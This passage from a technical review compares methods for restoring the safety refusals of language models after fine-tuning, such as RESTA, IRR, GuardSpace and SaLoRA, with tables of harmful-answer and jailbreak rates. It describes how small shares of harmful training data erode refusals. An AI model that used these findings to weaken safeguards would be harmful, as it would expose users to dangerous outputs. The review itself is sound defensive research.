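|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CATQA | 2.18 | 33.57 | 13.22 | 22.16 | 4.68 |
| HarmfulQA | 1.53 | 18.21 | 5.85 | 10.60 | 1.54 |
| AdversarialQA | 1.51 | 29.74 | 10.28 | 12.03 | 2.59 |
| DangerousQA | 1.51 | 7.83 | 2.46 | 4.84 | 0.65 |

RESTA removed 65% to 85% of the increase in harmful answers after LoRA, and at least 87% after full-parameter training. The CATQA row is the weakest evidence because the 100 questions used to make the safety vectors came from that set, but RESTA also removed a larger share after full-parameter training on the other three test sets.

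The fully fine-tuned models also kept more of their task gains after RESTA than the LoRA models did. Across the five tasks, they kept 91% to 105% of the gain, compared with 67% to 100% for LoRA. Their accuracy on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, was 22.74% before training, 31.39% after training and 31.84% after RESTA. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, the corresponding scores were 11.59%, 18.29% and 17.68%, which means they solved one fewer of the 164 problems after RESTA.

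Methods in this literature rarely work better on full updates than on low-rank ones, but rank may not explain this result. The fully fine-tuned models had lost fewer refusals before the safety vector was added. The two safety vectors also came from different training runs, so adding half of one could be a much larger correction than adding half of the other. Comparing the norm of γS with the norm of ΔW in each case would show whether the corrections were similar in size relative to the updates.

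The repair was also weaker outside English. On a Vietnamese translation of CATQA, two fully fine-tuned models gave harmful answers to 45.46% of the questions on average. RESTA reduced this to 24.09%, still more than twice the aligned model's 10.20%. On Zhou and colleagues' Chinese medical dialogues, RESTA more than halved the overlap between the model's answers and the reference answers, so the same kind of vector can greatly reduce performance on one task while barely affecting another.

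### Merging only the layers that deviate

If the damage is concentrated in some layers, a repair could leave the others alone. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, use Safe LoRA's cosine score to choose which updates to repair. They don't project the chosen updates. They mix each one with the matching update from a safe model, which they make by giving the aligned model extra training on harmful requests with safe answers:

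```
if score < τ:   ΔW_merged = α ΔW + (1 - α) ΔW_safe
otherwise:      ΔW_merged = ΔW
```

If ΔW_safe were zero, SafeMERGE would shrink the selected updates by a constant factor and leave the rest unchanged. Any benefit beyond averaging must therefore come from the choice of layers or the extra safety training.

Djuhera and colleagues tested four models with rank-8 LoRA on the query and value matrices. The next table gives their results after training on GSM8K. Each cell shows the share of the task gain that the repaired model kept, followed by the percentage of harmful answers on the DirectHarm test set.

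| Model (harmful answers: aligned / fine-tuned) | RESTA | Combining with the aligned model | Safe LoRA | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat (5.0 / 27.8) | 48%; 7.5 | 69%; 9.5 | 74%; 10.2 | 91%; 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (11.3 / 28.3) | 9%; 11.9 | 74%; 13.5 | 92%; 15.1 | 106%; 8.8 |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct (18.2 / 25.3) | 20%; 18.8 | 93%; 17.4 | 136%; 22.3 | 124%; 8.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct (14.2 / 22.1) | 8%; 18.3 | 50%; 17.7 | 105%; 19.4 | 106%; 10.1 |

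SafeMERGE performed best overall in these tests. On three of the four models, it also produced fewer harmful answers than the aligned model gave before fine-tuning. Undoing the damage from fine-tuning wouldn't normally make a model safer than it was originally, so the safe model's additional training probably contributed. Merging every layer with the same safe model, using the best α for full merging, would show how much selecting layers matters. Djuhera and colleagues found that merging more layers improved safety but reduced task performance, and that merging only eight already helped considerably.

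The column for combining with the aligned model does not reliably test the averaging baseline. Djuhera and colleagues present it as Farn and colleagues' method, but their formula adds 0.5 times the aligned weights to the full fine-tuned weights, which, taken literally, would make the weights about 1.5 times their proper size. They also report a single setting for all models, while Farn and colleagues chose λ separately for each task.

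Their case for a score based on direction also has a weak point. When they selected layers by Euclidean distance, which grows with the size of the update, the repaired Llama 3.1 model scored 42.10% on GSM8K, compared with 73.80% for the aligned model before training on the task data. Mixing two small updates would not normally make a model that much worse than its starting point, so something other than the choice of layers may have gone wrong.

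The mixing formula applies unchanged to full updates, and the safe model can also be trained with all its weights. The selection step is less certain to work, because Safe LoRA's score may select almost every matrix of a full update or almost none. Djuhera and colleagues tested the method only with LoRA.

### Resetting individual weights

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff*, select individual weights instead of layers. Their method, IRR, stands for Identify, Remove and Recalibrate. It starts from a safety vector like RESTA's, made with 1,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs, and looks for weights that fine-tuning moved in the opposite direction. It then ranks these weights by their Fisher importance, a measure of how strongly each one affects the probability of a refusal:

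```
Candidates:   ΔW_i · S_i ≤ 0
Importance:   F_i = average of (∂ log p(refusal) / ∂W_i)²
Reset:        the top ρ% of candidates, ranked by F_i
```

In the two-by-two example, the candidates are the top-right weight, where −4 and 2 have opposite signs, and the bottom-left weight, where 8 and −4 do. If ρ is 50% and the bottom-left weight matters more for refusals, IRR resets that weight to its aligned value.

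Resetting a weight can remove something that the task needs, so IRR adjusts the remaining weights to compensate. The adjustment uses a matrix H, which records how strongly the inputs to a layer vary together on task data:

```
adjustment = -(ΔW_i / [H⁻¹]_ii) · (column i of H⁻¹)
```

Suppose that the two inputs in the example are equally strong and partly correlated:

```
H = [ 1    0.5 ]      H⁻¹ = [  1.33  -0.67 ]
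    [ 0.5  1   ]            [ -0.67   1.33 ]

adjustment for the 8 = -(8 / 1.33) · (1.33, -0.67) = (-8, +4)
```

The bottom row of the update changes from (8, 3) to (0, 7). Because the second input often rises with the first, increasing its weight by 4 makes up for part of the effect lost by zeroing the first weight. If the inputs were uncorrelated, the second weight would stay at 3.

IRR can change a large part of the model. If the signs of the update and the safety vector were unrelated, about half of the weights would be candidates for resetting. Wu and colleagues set ρ to 60% for mathematics, 10% for programming and 80% for Chinese, which would mean resetting roughly 30%, 5% and 40% of all weights. The best setting therefore varies widely between tasks, and a user would need both safety and task tests to find it.

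In full-parameter training, the rule for choosing candidates also includes weights that didn't change, because their product is zero, although resetting them does nothing. This would matter little for most supervised fine-tuning. After reinforcement learning, however, most of the stored weights can be unchanged, so many resets could be wasted on them. Excluding unchanged weights would solve the problem.

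*Safe Delta* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also chooses among individual weight changes, but it limits the total loss of safety. It estimates how much the changes weaken safety and keeps those that preserve the most task performance within that limit. It then adds a compensation vector to reduce the remaining safety loss, whereas IRR's compensation protects task performance.

Suppose the safety budget allows a loss of 4 units. Change A adds 10 units of task performance and reduces safety by 8, B adds 6 and reduces it by 2, and C adds 5 and reduces it by 2. The best choice is B and C, although A is the most useful change on its own. With more harmful data, the safety losses would be larger, so fewer changes would fit within the same budget. IRR's fixed percentage doesn't adapt in this way. Lu and colleagues report that Safe Delta preserved safety on four varied datasets without reducing the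 gains from harmless datasets.

Methods that revert selected weight changes don't require the update to be low-rank. Resetting some entries of a low-rank matrix usually raises its rank, so a repaired LoRA update may no longer fit into an adapter of the original size. A full update doesn't have to fit into an adapter, so these methods suit full-parameter training better in this respect.

### A direct comparison on a fully fine-tuned model

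Wu and colleagues compared IRR, RESTA and Safe LoRA on Llama-2-7B-Chat after full-parameter training on GSM8K and on a set of programming instructions. All three methods used the same safety vector. The safety scores are the percentages of answers that the MD-Judge classifier labelled harmless, first for plain harmful requests and then for jailbreak prompts.

| Model | GSM8K | Safety after maths | Jailbreak safety after maths | HumanEval | Safety after code | Jailbreak safety after code |
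|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 22.74 | 99.95 | 82.96 | 11.59 | 99.95 | 82.96 |
| Fine-tuned | 43.06 | 80.12 | 35.25 | 19.02 | 69.99 | 27.44 |
| Safe LoRA | 22.61 | 99.91 | 82.93 | 11.89 | 99.85 | 79.35 |
| RESTA | 41.93 | 99.26 | 76.98 | 14.88 | 98.76 | 78.60 |
| IRR | 42.91 | 99.56 | 79.65 | 18.96 | 98.96 | 81.12 |

The aligned model's two task scores come from Bhardwaj and colleagues, who may have used a slightly different test procedure. Its safety scores are derived from the differences Wu and colleagues report.

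Safe LoRA's task scores nearly match those of the aligned model, so it removed almost everything the model had learned in fine-tuning. This would follow from its algebra if most of the matrices fell below the threshold. RESTA kept about 94% of the gain in mathematics but only 44% in programming. IRR kept about 99% of both gains.

Both RESTA and IRR restored nearly all refusals of plain harmful requests. On average, jailbreaks remained somewhat more effective than before fine-tuning, but results varied widely by attack. After the mathematics training, the IRR model responded harmlessly to 91% of prompts from the AutoDAN attack and 60% of those from GPTFuzzer, compared with 65% and 75% for the Safe LoRA model. If the Safe LoRA model behaves like the aligned one, IRR made the model more resistant to AutoDAN but left it more vulnerable to GPTFuzzer.

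Wu and colleagues also trained a model on Chinese instructions, but those results are hard to use because at least some of the scores are probably copying errors. Safe LoRA's scores are identical to its scores for mathematics in every column, and RESTA and IRR have the same scores as each other on all three sets of plain harmful requests.

The comparison doesn't include averaging, but one control experiment comes close. Wu and colleagues reset randomly chosen weights instead of the ones IRR selects. Resetting a random share p of the weights has the same average effect as multiplying the update by 1 − p. The random version usually lost considerably more task performance than IRR as safety improved, which suggests that IRR's selection contributes something. DARE also resets random weights but enlarges the remaining changes to keep the average update the same, and it left the mathematics model's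 safety score almost unchanged at 80.20.

Random resetting is still a weaker baseline than averaging. It produces the same smaller update as averaging, plus noise, because each weight keeps either all of its change or none of it. If p is 30%, the noise accounts for 30% of the remaining squared size. Averaging adds no such noise, so it could do better than random resetting. Testing it properly would take nine merged models, one for each λ from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, and no further training.

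In IRR, ranking weights by Fisher importance alone, without checking whether their changes oppose the safety vector, lost much of the task performance. Leaving out the compensation made little difference, which is useful for anyone short of time or memory because compensation is the step that needs task data and an inverse matrix for every layer.

The full IRR procedure is feasible for a fully fine-tuned model. On one 80-gigabyte GPU, it took 260 seconds for the 7-billion-parameter model with 64 task examples, compared with 68 seconds for a LoRA model. IRR processes one layer at a time. The Fisher scores come from the aligned model, so a user can calculate them once and reuse them for later repairs.

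### Whether the ranking changes with LoRA

Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison with LoRA on Llama 2 and found the same pattern, with IRR ahead of the other methods at a given level of safety. They show these results as curves for varying repair strengths. The averages for mathematics across ten values of ρ, again with 64 task examples, give a more precise comparison of IRR itself:

| Type of training | GSM8K after IRR | Safety | Jailbreak safety |
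|---|---|---|---|
| Full-parameter | 42.02 | 99.12 | 83.74 |
| LoRA | 35.66 | 99.53 | 81.13 |

IRR restored refusals about equally well in both cases. The six-point gap in mathematics mostly reflects how much each model had learned, since the full-parameter model scored 43.06 without IRR.

Safe LoRA and RESTA rank differently in the two published comparisons. Djuhera and colleagues' LoRA experiments covered four models and two tasks. In all eight combinations, Safe LoRA kept more of the task gain than RESTA but left more harmful answers on DirectHarm. In Wu and colleagues' full-parameter experiments, Safe LoRA lost far more of the gain than RESTA but restored more refusals.

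Full rank may be one reason for the reversal, but the settings also differed. Djuhera and colleagues adjusted Safe LoRA's threshold for each model, and they built RESTA's vector from other harmful data because the original set wasn't available. A vector with a larger norm would reduce task performance more at the same γ. The reversal suggests that a ranking of methods under LoRA may not hold for full-parameter training, but it doesn't isolate the effect of rank.

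### Fully fine-tuned models may be easier to merge

Research on merging models gives another reason to expect LoRA and full fine-tuning to differ. *Model merging with SVD to tie the Knots* (2024) examines why merging methods that work for fully fine-tuned models often do worse with LoRA. The researchers fine-tuned CLIP vision models on different tasks and passed the same inputs through the updates from each pair of models. They compared the outputs using centred kernel alignment, a similarity measure that is close to 1 when two sets of activations have the same structure. The similarity was very high for fully fine-tuned models and much lower for LoRA models.

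Their tentative explanation is that a LoRA update can respond to only a few directions, which differ between tasks. Full updates cover many directions, so full updates for different tasks are more likely to process an input similarly.

The same paper uses a tiny network to show that perpendicular updates can still interfere. The network multiplies its input by w₁, replaces negative results with zero and multiplies by w₂. Both weights start at zero:

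```
Model A:   w₁ =  1,  w₂ = 1      responds to positive inputs
Model B:   w₁ = -1,  w₂ = 1      responds to negative inputs
A + B:     w₁ =  0,  w₂ = 2      outputs zero for every input
```

The two updates, (1, 1) and (−1, 1), are perpendicular because their dot product is zero, yet adding them destroys both skills. A safety vector perpendicular to a task update may therefore still damage the task, or the task update may stop the safety vector from working.

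The remedy, called KnOTS, places the LoRA updates side by side and applies one singular value decomposition to all of them. The updates then share one set of output directions, and a merging method combines only the parts that differ. This improved existing methods by up to 4.3%. KnOTS would not change a plain weighted sum, such as RESTA or averaging, because adding the parts and multiplying by the shared directions gives the same result as adding the original updates. It makes a difference only for methods that discard small entries or resolve sign conflicts.

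Newer merging methods may further reduce LoRA's disadvantage. *PACT* (2026) describes a method that scored higher than KnOTS on the same rank-16 vision models. The method was designed for full weight differences, and its LoRA version decomposes only the small matrix A, which has the same input directions as the whole update.

These experiments are about merging several useful skills, mostly in vision models. RESTA's better results after full-parameter training fit the pattern, but the smaller initial damage or the different safety vectors could equally explain them.

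### Where these methods assume a small update

All of these methods can handle any rank, but most become less reliable as the weights move further from the aligned model. For RESTA, the reason is that a fixed correction falls behind. Suppose that fine-tuning moves the weights by a distance d against the safety direction, and the safety loss is ½d². A correction of 1 then has these effects:

| Distance moved | Loss before repair | Loss after repair | Damage removed |
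|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 75% |
| 4 | 8 | 4.5 | 44% |
| 8 | 32 | 24.5 | 23% |

A larger γ would compensate, but it would also add more of the vector's side effects. This calculation also assumes that the same direction still controls refusals. Bhardwaj and colleagues measure the safety vector at the aligned weights, and adding it after a long training run may have a different effect, as in the tiny network above.

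IRR's Fisher scores have the same weakness because they measure the aligned model's sensitivity to small changes. A weight that had little influence on refusals before fine-tuning could have a great deal afterwards. The ranking also ignores how far each weight moved. Under the usual quadratic estimate, moving a weight with Fisher score F by a distance d raises the loss by about ½Fd². If one weight has a quarter of another's Fisher score but moved four times as far, it does four times the damage, yet IRR would reset the other weight first.

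The compensation step is less sensitive to the size of the weight changes. Within a single layer, the squared output error is exactly quadratic in the weights, so the formula is also correct for large changes if the layer's inputs stay the same. But resetting weights in early layers changes the inputs to later ones, and these effects accumulate when IRR resets a third of the model.

A safety budget such as Safe Delta's depends on estimating how much each weight change harms safety, and separate estimates can miss how changes combine. If the safety loss is (x + y)², moving either weight from 0 to 1 raises the loss by 1, but moving both raises it by 4. With a hundred such weights, the separate estimates add up to 100, while the true increase is 10,000. Full-parameter training can change billions of weights at once, so a budget that ignores these interactions could badly underestimate the damage,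 even when every individual change is tiny.

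## Null-space constraints built from activations

A null-space constraint allows only weight changes that leave a matrix's output the same on a recorded set of activations. If the activations come from harmful prompts, fine-tuning cannot change how the matrix responds to them, whatever the rank of the update. But nearly all tests of whether this protects refusals have used LoRA. In full-parameter training, the guarantee also depends on the embeddings, normalisation weights and output layer, which LoRA normally leaves frozen.

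### How the projector works

The method starts by running the aligned model on a few hundred harmful prompts. For each weight matrix, a researcher saves the input vector at every token and makes these vectors the columns of a matrix X. The researcher then computes the covariance matrix C = XXᵀ and its eigenvectors, which are perpendicular directions in the input space. Each eigenvalue is the total squared length of the saved vectors along its direction, so an eigenvalue of zero means that no saved vector has a component in that direction. The eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero form the columns of Q₀, and the projector onto their span is P = Q₀Q₀ᵀ.

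Suppose that a matrix has three inputs and the prompts produce the activations (1, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 0):

```
X = [ 1  2 ]     C = XXᵀ = [ 5  5  0 ]     P = [  0.5  -0.5  0 ]
    [ 1  2 ]               [ 5  5  0 ]         [ -0.5   0.5  0 ]
    [ 0  0 ]               [ 0  0  0 ]         [  0     0    1 ]
```

The only non-zero eigenvalue is 10, in the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0). Multiplying an update row of (4, 2, 3) by P gives (1, −1, 3). This projected row, like any other row multiplied by P, gives 0 for both recorded activations because PX = 0. It still changes the output by 3 for an input of (0, 0, 1).

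Recorded activations rarely have an exact null space. If 520 prompts average 20 tokens each, they produce 10,400 vectors, enough to span all 4,096 input dimensions of an attention matrix. Every eigenvalue is then above zero, so P is the zero matrix and the model can't learn anything. To avoid this, the projector needs a cutoff below which eigenvalues count as zero.

With a cutoff, the protection is only approximate. If the example had a third activation of (0, 0, 0.01), its direction would have an eigenvalue of 0.0001. A cutoff of 0.0005 would then leave P unchanged, and the projected row would change the output for this activation by 0.03. An update ten times larger would change it by 0.3. The effect of a fixed cutoff also depends on the amount of data. Recording every prompt twice doubles all the eigenvalues, which can push some over the cutoff unless the researcher divides C by the number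 of tokens.

### GuardSpace: projecting the input of an adapter

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, apply this projector to LoRA in a method called GuardSpace. They place P to the right of the adapter, so it filters the input before A and B act on it:

```
W  = W' + B A P
W' = W₀ - B₀ A₀ P
```

The subtraction in the second line makes the model start from its aligned weights W₀. Training then changes only B and A, while W' and P stay frozen.

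GuardSpace also chooses the adapter's starting values, B₀ and A₀. It multiplies W₀ by C, which emphasises the directions that harmful prompts use, and takes the singular value decomposition of the product. It then uses the inverse of C to undo the multiplication, and builds the adapter from the 128 components with the smallest singular values, which should matter least for refusals. This step needs C to be invertible, but the projector needs C to have eigenvalues at or near zero. Zhang, Yang and colleagues make C invertible by adding a small amount to its diagonal. They describe the projector using eigenvalues that equal zero and give no cutoff for near-zero ones.

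They used 520 AdvBench prompts for the initialisation and 520 prompts from another dataset for the projector. They call the second dataset RealToxicityPrompts, but their citation and link lead to SORRY-Bench, which is a different one. They then fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 100 of them harmful. Each cell below gives the percentage of harmful answers to unseen malicious prompts, as judged by a moderation classifier, followed by task accuracy. SST-2 tests sentiment classification and AG News tests topic classification.

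| Model and task | Before training | LoRA | Safe LoRA | GuardSpace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, SST-2 | 2.4; 28.9 | 48.0; 94.5 | 11.2; 89.2 | 1.2; 95.6 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, AG News | 2.4; 64.7 | 17.6; 84.3 | 5.6; 81.2 | 2.4; 85.6 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, GSM8K | 2.4; 13.8 | 56.0; 23.8 | 36.0; 23.6 | 3.6; 28.0 |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, GSM8K | 4.8; 49.0 | 30.0; 66.4 | 10.4; 50.4 | 3.2; 65.4 |
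| Gemma-2-9B-IT, GSM8K | 2.0; 77.2 | 50.0; 69.8 | 6.0; 77.0 | 2.8; 70.2 |

GuardSpace kept the rate of harmful answers close to its original level in all five cases. On Qwen it also kept 94% of LoRA's task gain, whereas Safe LoRA kept 8%. There was no task gain to compare on Gemma, because fine-tuning made it worse at mathematics. In the Llama GSM8K experiment, raising the share of harmful training examples from zero to 20% increased the rate of harmful answers from 8.8% to 60.0% with LoRA, while with GuardSpace the rate went from 2.8% to 2.4%.

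The projector accounts for almost all of the protection. With the projector and an ordinary LoRA initialisation, 5.2% of Llama's answers were harmful and it scored 26.2% on GSM8K. With the special initialisation and no projector, 52.0% of its answers were harmful and it scored 28.6%. The initialisation therefore seems to help mainly with task performance, though even this benefit is uncertain because the standard LoRA baseline had rank 8, while GuardSpace's adapters apparently had rank 128 and so sixteen times as many trainable parameters.

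### SaLoRA: projecting the output instead

Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, also protect activations recorded on harmful prompts, but their method does not keep those activations fixed. They feed the model about 300 harmful prompts with safe answers and record the output WX of each adapted matrix. The 32 strongest output directions form the columns of U, and a frozen module removes those directions from whatever the adapter adds:

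```
W = W' + (I - UUᵀ) B A
```

Suppose the aligned matrix outputs (5, 0) for a harmful prompt, and an unconstrained update would add (−2, 3). SaLoRA protects the first output direction and lets the second change, so the new output is (5, 3). An input-side projector that covers this prompt would keep the output at (5, 0). SaLoRA's constraint is therefore weaker, because it preserves the main safety features but lets the update add new features.

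Li and colleagues chose this target after training a simple classifier on the internal features of Llama-2-7B-Chat to tell harmful prompts with safe answers from benign ones. The classifier's accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points at each layer after LoRA fine-tuning, but was close to the original after SaLoRA.

Four models were trained for one pass over Alpaca and tested on AdvBench prompts that had not been used to record activations. For rank-32 adapters, the table gives the percentage of responses that Llama Guard 3 classified as unsafe.

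| Model | Before training | LoRA | Safe LoRA | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.0 | 31.7 | 14.5 | 4.4 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.0 | 13.8 | 9.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.4 | 8.7 | 6.7 | 1.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 47.8 | 71.7 | 66.7 | 36.5 |

Preserving existing features can't by itself explain why Mistral became safer than before training. Li and colleagues suggest that its safety features became relatively stronger as fine-tuning weakened other features.

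SaLoRA's task performance also depends on its initialisation, which takes the adapter's starting directions from the model's outputs on the fine-tuning data. On eight commonsense reasoning tasks, rank-32 SaLoRA averaged 62.3% and LoRA 60.5%, but without this initialisation SaLoRA did worse than LoRA. Li and colleagues think the frozen module interferes with the gradients and slows learning.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues could not reproduce SaLoRA's advantage. In their setup, it performed worse than every baseline they reported, so they left it out of the comparison. It may have done worse because a tenth of their training data was harmful, whereas Alpaca is benign. Harmful examples can teach a model to comply through the output directions that SaLoRA does not constrain.

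### SC-LoRA constrains only the starting point

*SC-LoRA* (Luo, Kuang et al., 2025) computes output covariances on task data and safety data, then subtracts the safety covariance, weighted by β, from the task covariance. The strongest directions of the difference are those that the task uses most and refusals use least, and SC-LoRA initializes the adapter in these directions. Training can still move the adapter out of them because its B matrix is free to change. Luo and colleagues list this as a limitation and warn that longer or harder training could erode the protection.

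Their experiments include unprotected full fine-tuning, which makes them useful for comparing it with LoRA. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 25,600 mathematics examples after replacing 1% of them with harmful ones.

| Training | Fully harmful answers | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 23.9% | 41.5% |
| LoRA, learning rate 0.00002 | 1.2% | 31.7% |
| LoRA, learning rate 0.0001 | 41.5% | 41.9% |
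| SC-LoRA, β = 0.9 | 1.2% | 45.3% |

LoRA looked far safer than full training at the same learning rate (0.00002), but it had also learned less. When a higher learning rate raised its accuracy to match full training, LoRA gave more harmful answers. These are single runs, but they support the suspicion that low rank protects refusals mostly by limiting how much the model learns.

### The full-parameter form

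GuardSpace's initialisation needs low rank because it selects a small set of components to train. In full-parameter training there is no small set to select. The projector has no such requirement, and replacing BA with an unrestricted matrix M of the same size as W₀ gives:

```
W = W₀ + M P,   with M = 0 at the start
```

If P protects 400 of 4,096 input directions, the update can still have rank up to 3,696. The gradient with respect to M is the ordinary gradient multiplied by P. Even if the optimiser moves M in a protected direction, multiplying by P removes that movement from W. Projecting the gradients and then updating W directly is less reliable, because optimisers such as Adam rescale each step after the projection.

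SaLoRA's module can also be applied to a full-parameter update M, giving W₀ + (I − UUᵀ)M. The projection would remove 32 of 4,096 output directions, so an update spread evenly over them would keep more than 99% of its squared size. SC-LoRA can't be adapted in the same way, because a full-parameter run has no adapter to initialise, and permanently confining the update to SC-LoRA's 128 directions would make it low-rank again.

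Removing GuardSpace's initialisation would probably reduce safety only slightly, since doing so in the LoRA experiment raised the share of harmful answers from 3.6% to 5.2%. The effect on task performance is harder to predict. Harmful and useful prompts activate overlapping directions, so the projector also blocks some useful changes, and when every matrix is trained, this restriction applies to all of them.

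### From one matrix to the whole network

GuardSpace's equation covers a single matrix, but it extends to the whole network by induction. If the embeddings have not changed, the query, key and value matrices of the first layer receive exactly the vectors saved for them on a recorded prompt, so their projected updates add nothing. Attention combines their outputs without any further weights, so the next matrix also receives its recorded inputs, and so do the MLP matrices after it. The second layer therefore starts from the same vectors as in the aligned model. The same argument applies to every later layer, so the final vector is the same, and an unchanged output layer produces the same next-token probabilities.

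The argument holds for an M of any size, unlike guarantees that apply only to small steps. But it requires an exact null space and a separate projector for every trained matrix. If any matrix is updated without one, later matrices can receive inputs that their projectors were not built for.

LoRA on the attention and MLP matrices meets the other conditions automatically, because it freezes everything else. Full-parameter training normally does not:

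- A change to the embeddings alters the first layer's inputs, so the induction fails at its first step.
- A change to the normalisation weights rescales each coordinate separately, which can turn a recorded activation towards an unprotected direction.
- A change to the output layer can alter the probabilities even if the final vector is the same.

Freezing these parts would restore the guarantee. In Llama-2-7B they hold about 262 million parameters, or 4% of the model. A less restrictive option is to give the output layer its own projector and freeze only the embeddings of tokens that occur in the recordings. Some models also add bias terms to their attention matrices. These act on every input, so they must stay frozen too.

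With an approximate null space, each step of the induction holds only approximately. A small change in one layer's output moves the next layer's inputs slightly away from the recorded ones, and the update there can amplify the difference. Saving the final weights in bfloat16 adds further error, because rounding can also change the weights along the protected directions.

The constraint's coverage of an answer also depends on which text the researcher records activations from. Each token's activations depend only on the tokens up to that point, so recording a prompt can fix the probabilities for the first token of the answer, but the rest of a refusal produces new activations that the recording doesn't include. Zhang, Yang and colleagues describe GuardSpace as recording only prompts, while SaLoRA records safe answers as well. Protecting the first token may still preserve much of the refusal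 behavior if alignment mostly shapes the opening of an answer, as one explanation of fragile refusals holds.

For a prompt outside the recordings, the constraint protects only the part of each activation that lies in recorded directions. GuardSpace's results suggest that this part can be large. After training on GSM8K, 24.8% of Llama 2's answers were harmful with 120 recorded prompts, compared with 4% to 6% with more than 220, beyond which further prompts made little difference. This is good evidence that protection extends to unrecorded plain harmful requests, but jailbreak prompts and requests in other languages may produce quite different activations.

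### Memory for Llama-2-7B

Matrices that receive the same input can share a projector, so each layer needs four. At 16 bits per number, the sizes are:

| Matrices that share the projector | Input width | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Query, key and value | 4,096 | 34 MB |
| Attention output | 4,096 | 34 MB |
| MLP gate and up | 4,096 | 34 MB |
| MLP down | 11,008 | 242 MB |

The total is about 343 MB per layer and 11 GB for all 32 layers, compared with 13.5 GB for the model. SaLoRA's module acts on outputs, which the matrices don't share, so storing it in full for all seven matrices in each layer would take about 21 GB.

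A cheaper way is to store only the protected directions. If these form the columns of Q₁, then P = I − Q₁Q₁ᵀ, and the projected update follows without ever building P:

```
M P = M - (M Q₁) Q₁ᵀ
```

With 256 protected directions for each input, Q₁ takes 12 MB per layer and 382 MB in total. If the prompts use more than half of the directions, storing the unused ones instead takes less memory, so storage never needs to exceed about 5.5 GB.

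Storage would be small if the activations from harmful prompts lie mainly along a few directions. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* that the eigenvalues of the covariances of such activations fall off steeply in Llama-2-7B-Chat. But eigenvalues measure squared length, so they fall faster than the lengths themselves, and ignoring a direction with a small eigenvalue may still allow some of the damage.

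Training in the form W₀ + MP requires both W₀ and M. Keeping a frozen 16-bit copy of the attention and MLP matrices takes another 13 GB, which may be more memory than the projectors need.

### Tests without adapters

No published experiment seems to protect refusals with an activation null space while training all the weights. The nearest use of the projector is in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, where Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) train a model to be safer and use the null space to protect its general abilities rather than its refusals.

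Their method, NSPO, records activations on 1,000 examples of common-sense, mathematics and coding tasks. It builds P with an eigenvalue cutoff of 0.0005, then multiplies every safety gradient by P during reinforcement learning. The equations project the gradient of a whole weight matrix, and the listed training settings include no adapter rank, so these are probably full-parameter updates. Niu and colleagues trained on 11,000 safety examples, with rewards from a safety classifier. The table compares NSPO with direct preference optimisation (DPO) on safety labels alone. All figures are percentages. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench are sets of harmful requests.

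| Model and training | HarmBench ASR | SORRY-Bench ASR | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, before | 7.50 | 34.15 | 75.44 | 63.79 |
| DPO on safety labels | 5.67 | 14.83 | 62.55 | 57.78 |
| NSPO | 0.18 | 16.81 | 76.42 | 63.64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before | 13.83 | 41.88 | 81.65 | 71.71 |
| DPO on safety labels | 18.33 | 40.91 | 80.67 | 71.35 |
| NSPO | 0.50 | 19.54 | 81.96 | 71.74 |

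The two methods differ in more than the projector, so it is more informative to compare NSPO with the same reinforcement learning without the projector. That training also improved safety, but the model lost much of its general ability. Adding the usual penalty for drifting from the original model preserved general ability but lost much of the safety improvement. NSPO largely avoided both losses, although Llama's AlpacaEval score for following instructions fell from 96.15% to 93.23%.

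When Niu and colleagues recorded more general examples, the method protected more directions and the null space shrank. This preserved general ability better but left the model less safe. Lowering the cutoff had the same effect. If the method were instead used to protect refusals while the model learned a new task, recording more harmful prompts would probably protect refusals better but make the task harder to learn.

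The projector added modest computation. On Llama, a training step took 84.8 seconds with it and 81.2 without, and peak GPU memory rose from 68.7 to 72.1 GB. Niu and colleagues kept the projectors in main memory and loaded one layer's at a time. It is less clear that the protection would transfer to ordinary fine-tuning. NSPO used a learning rate of 0.000001, and reinforcement learning tends to make small updates, so the projected updates could do little harm to safety even though the null space was approximate.

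WSR-Tune, a related method from Kim and colleagues, protects refusals in full-parameter training. It records activations on harmful prompts with refusals, computes the eigenvectors U of their covariance, and rewrites each weight matrix W as WU. Each column of WU is W's output for one eigenvector. Freezing every column with a positive eigenvalue would impose exactly the null-space constraint. WSR-Tune instead freezes the individual entries with the largest gradients on safety data, so outputs on the recorded prompts can still change.

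In one comparison, a safety-trained Llama-2-7B was fine-tuned on a downstream task, then scored on direct harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak. The scores were averaged, with lower being safer. Full fine-tuning scored 53.84. Freezing the most safety-relevant 10% of the original weights lowered this to 33.95, and freezing 50% lowered it to 18.43. WSR-Tune reached 14.67 by freezing only 10% of the rewritten entries. Using activation directions more than halved the score for the same number of frozen entries, which is the best evidence so far that these directions are useful when every matrix can change. The comparison doesn't include the score before fine-tuning or the accuracy on the task, so WSR-Tune may have been safer partly because it learned less.

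## Gradient projection, penalties and frozen weights during full training

Methods that act on each training step can handle full-rank updates because every trained weight has a gradient, whatever the rank of the final update. One of them, SPF, preserved refusals and kept nearly all of the task gain in experiments that probably trained every weight. But its theoretical guarantee assumes plain gradient descent, and the Adam optimiser can undo a gradient projection. Weight freezing has the clearest full-parameter tests, while the main results for the AsFT penalty and for continual-learning methods come from rank-8 LoRA adapters.

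### SPF blocks the strongest safety directions

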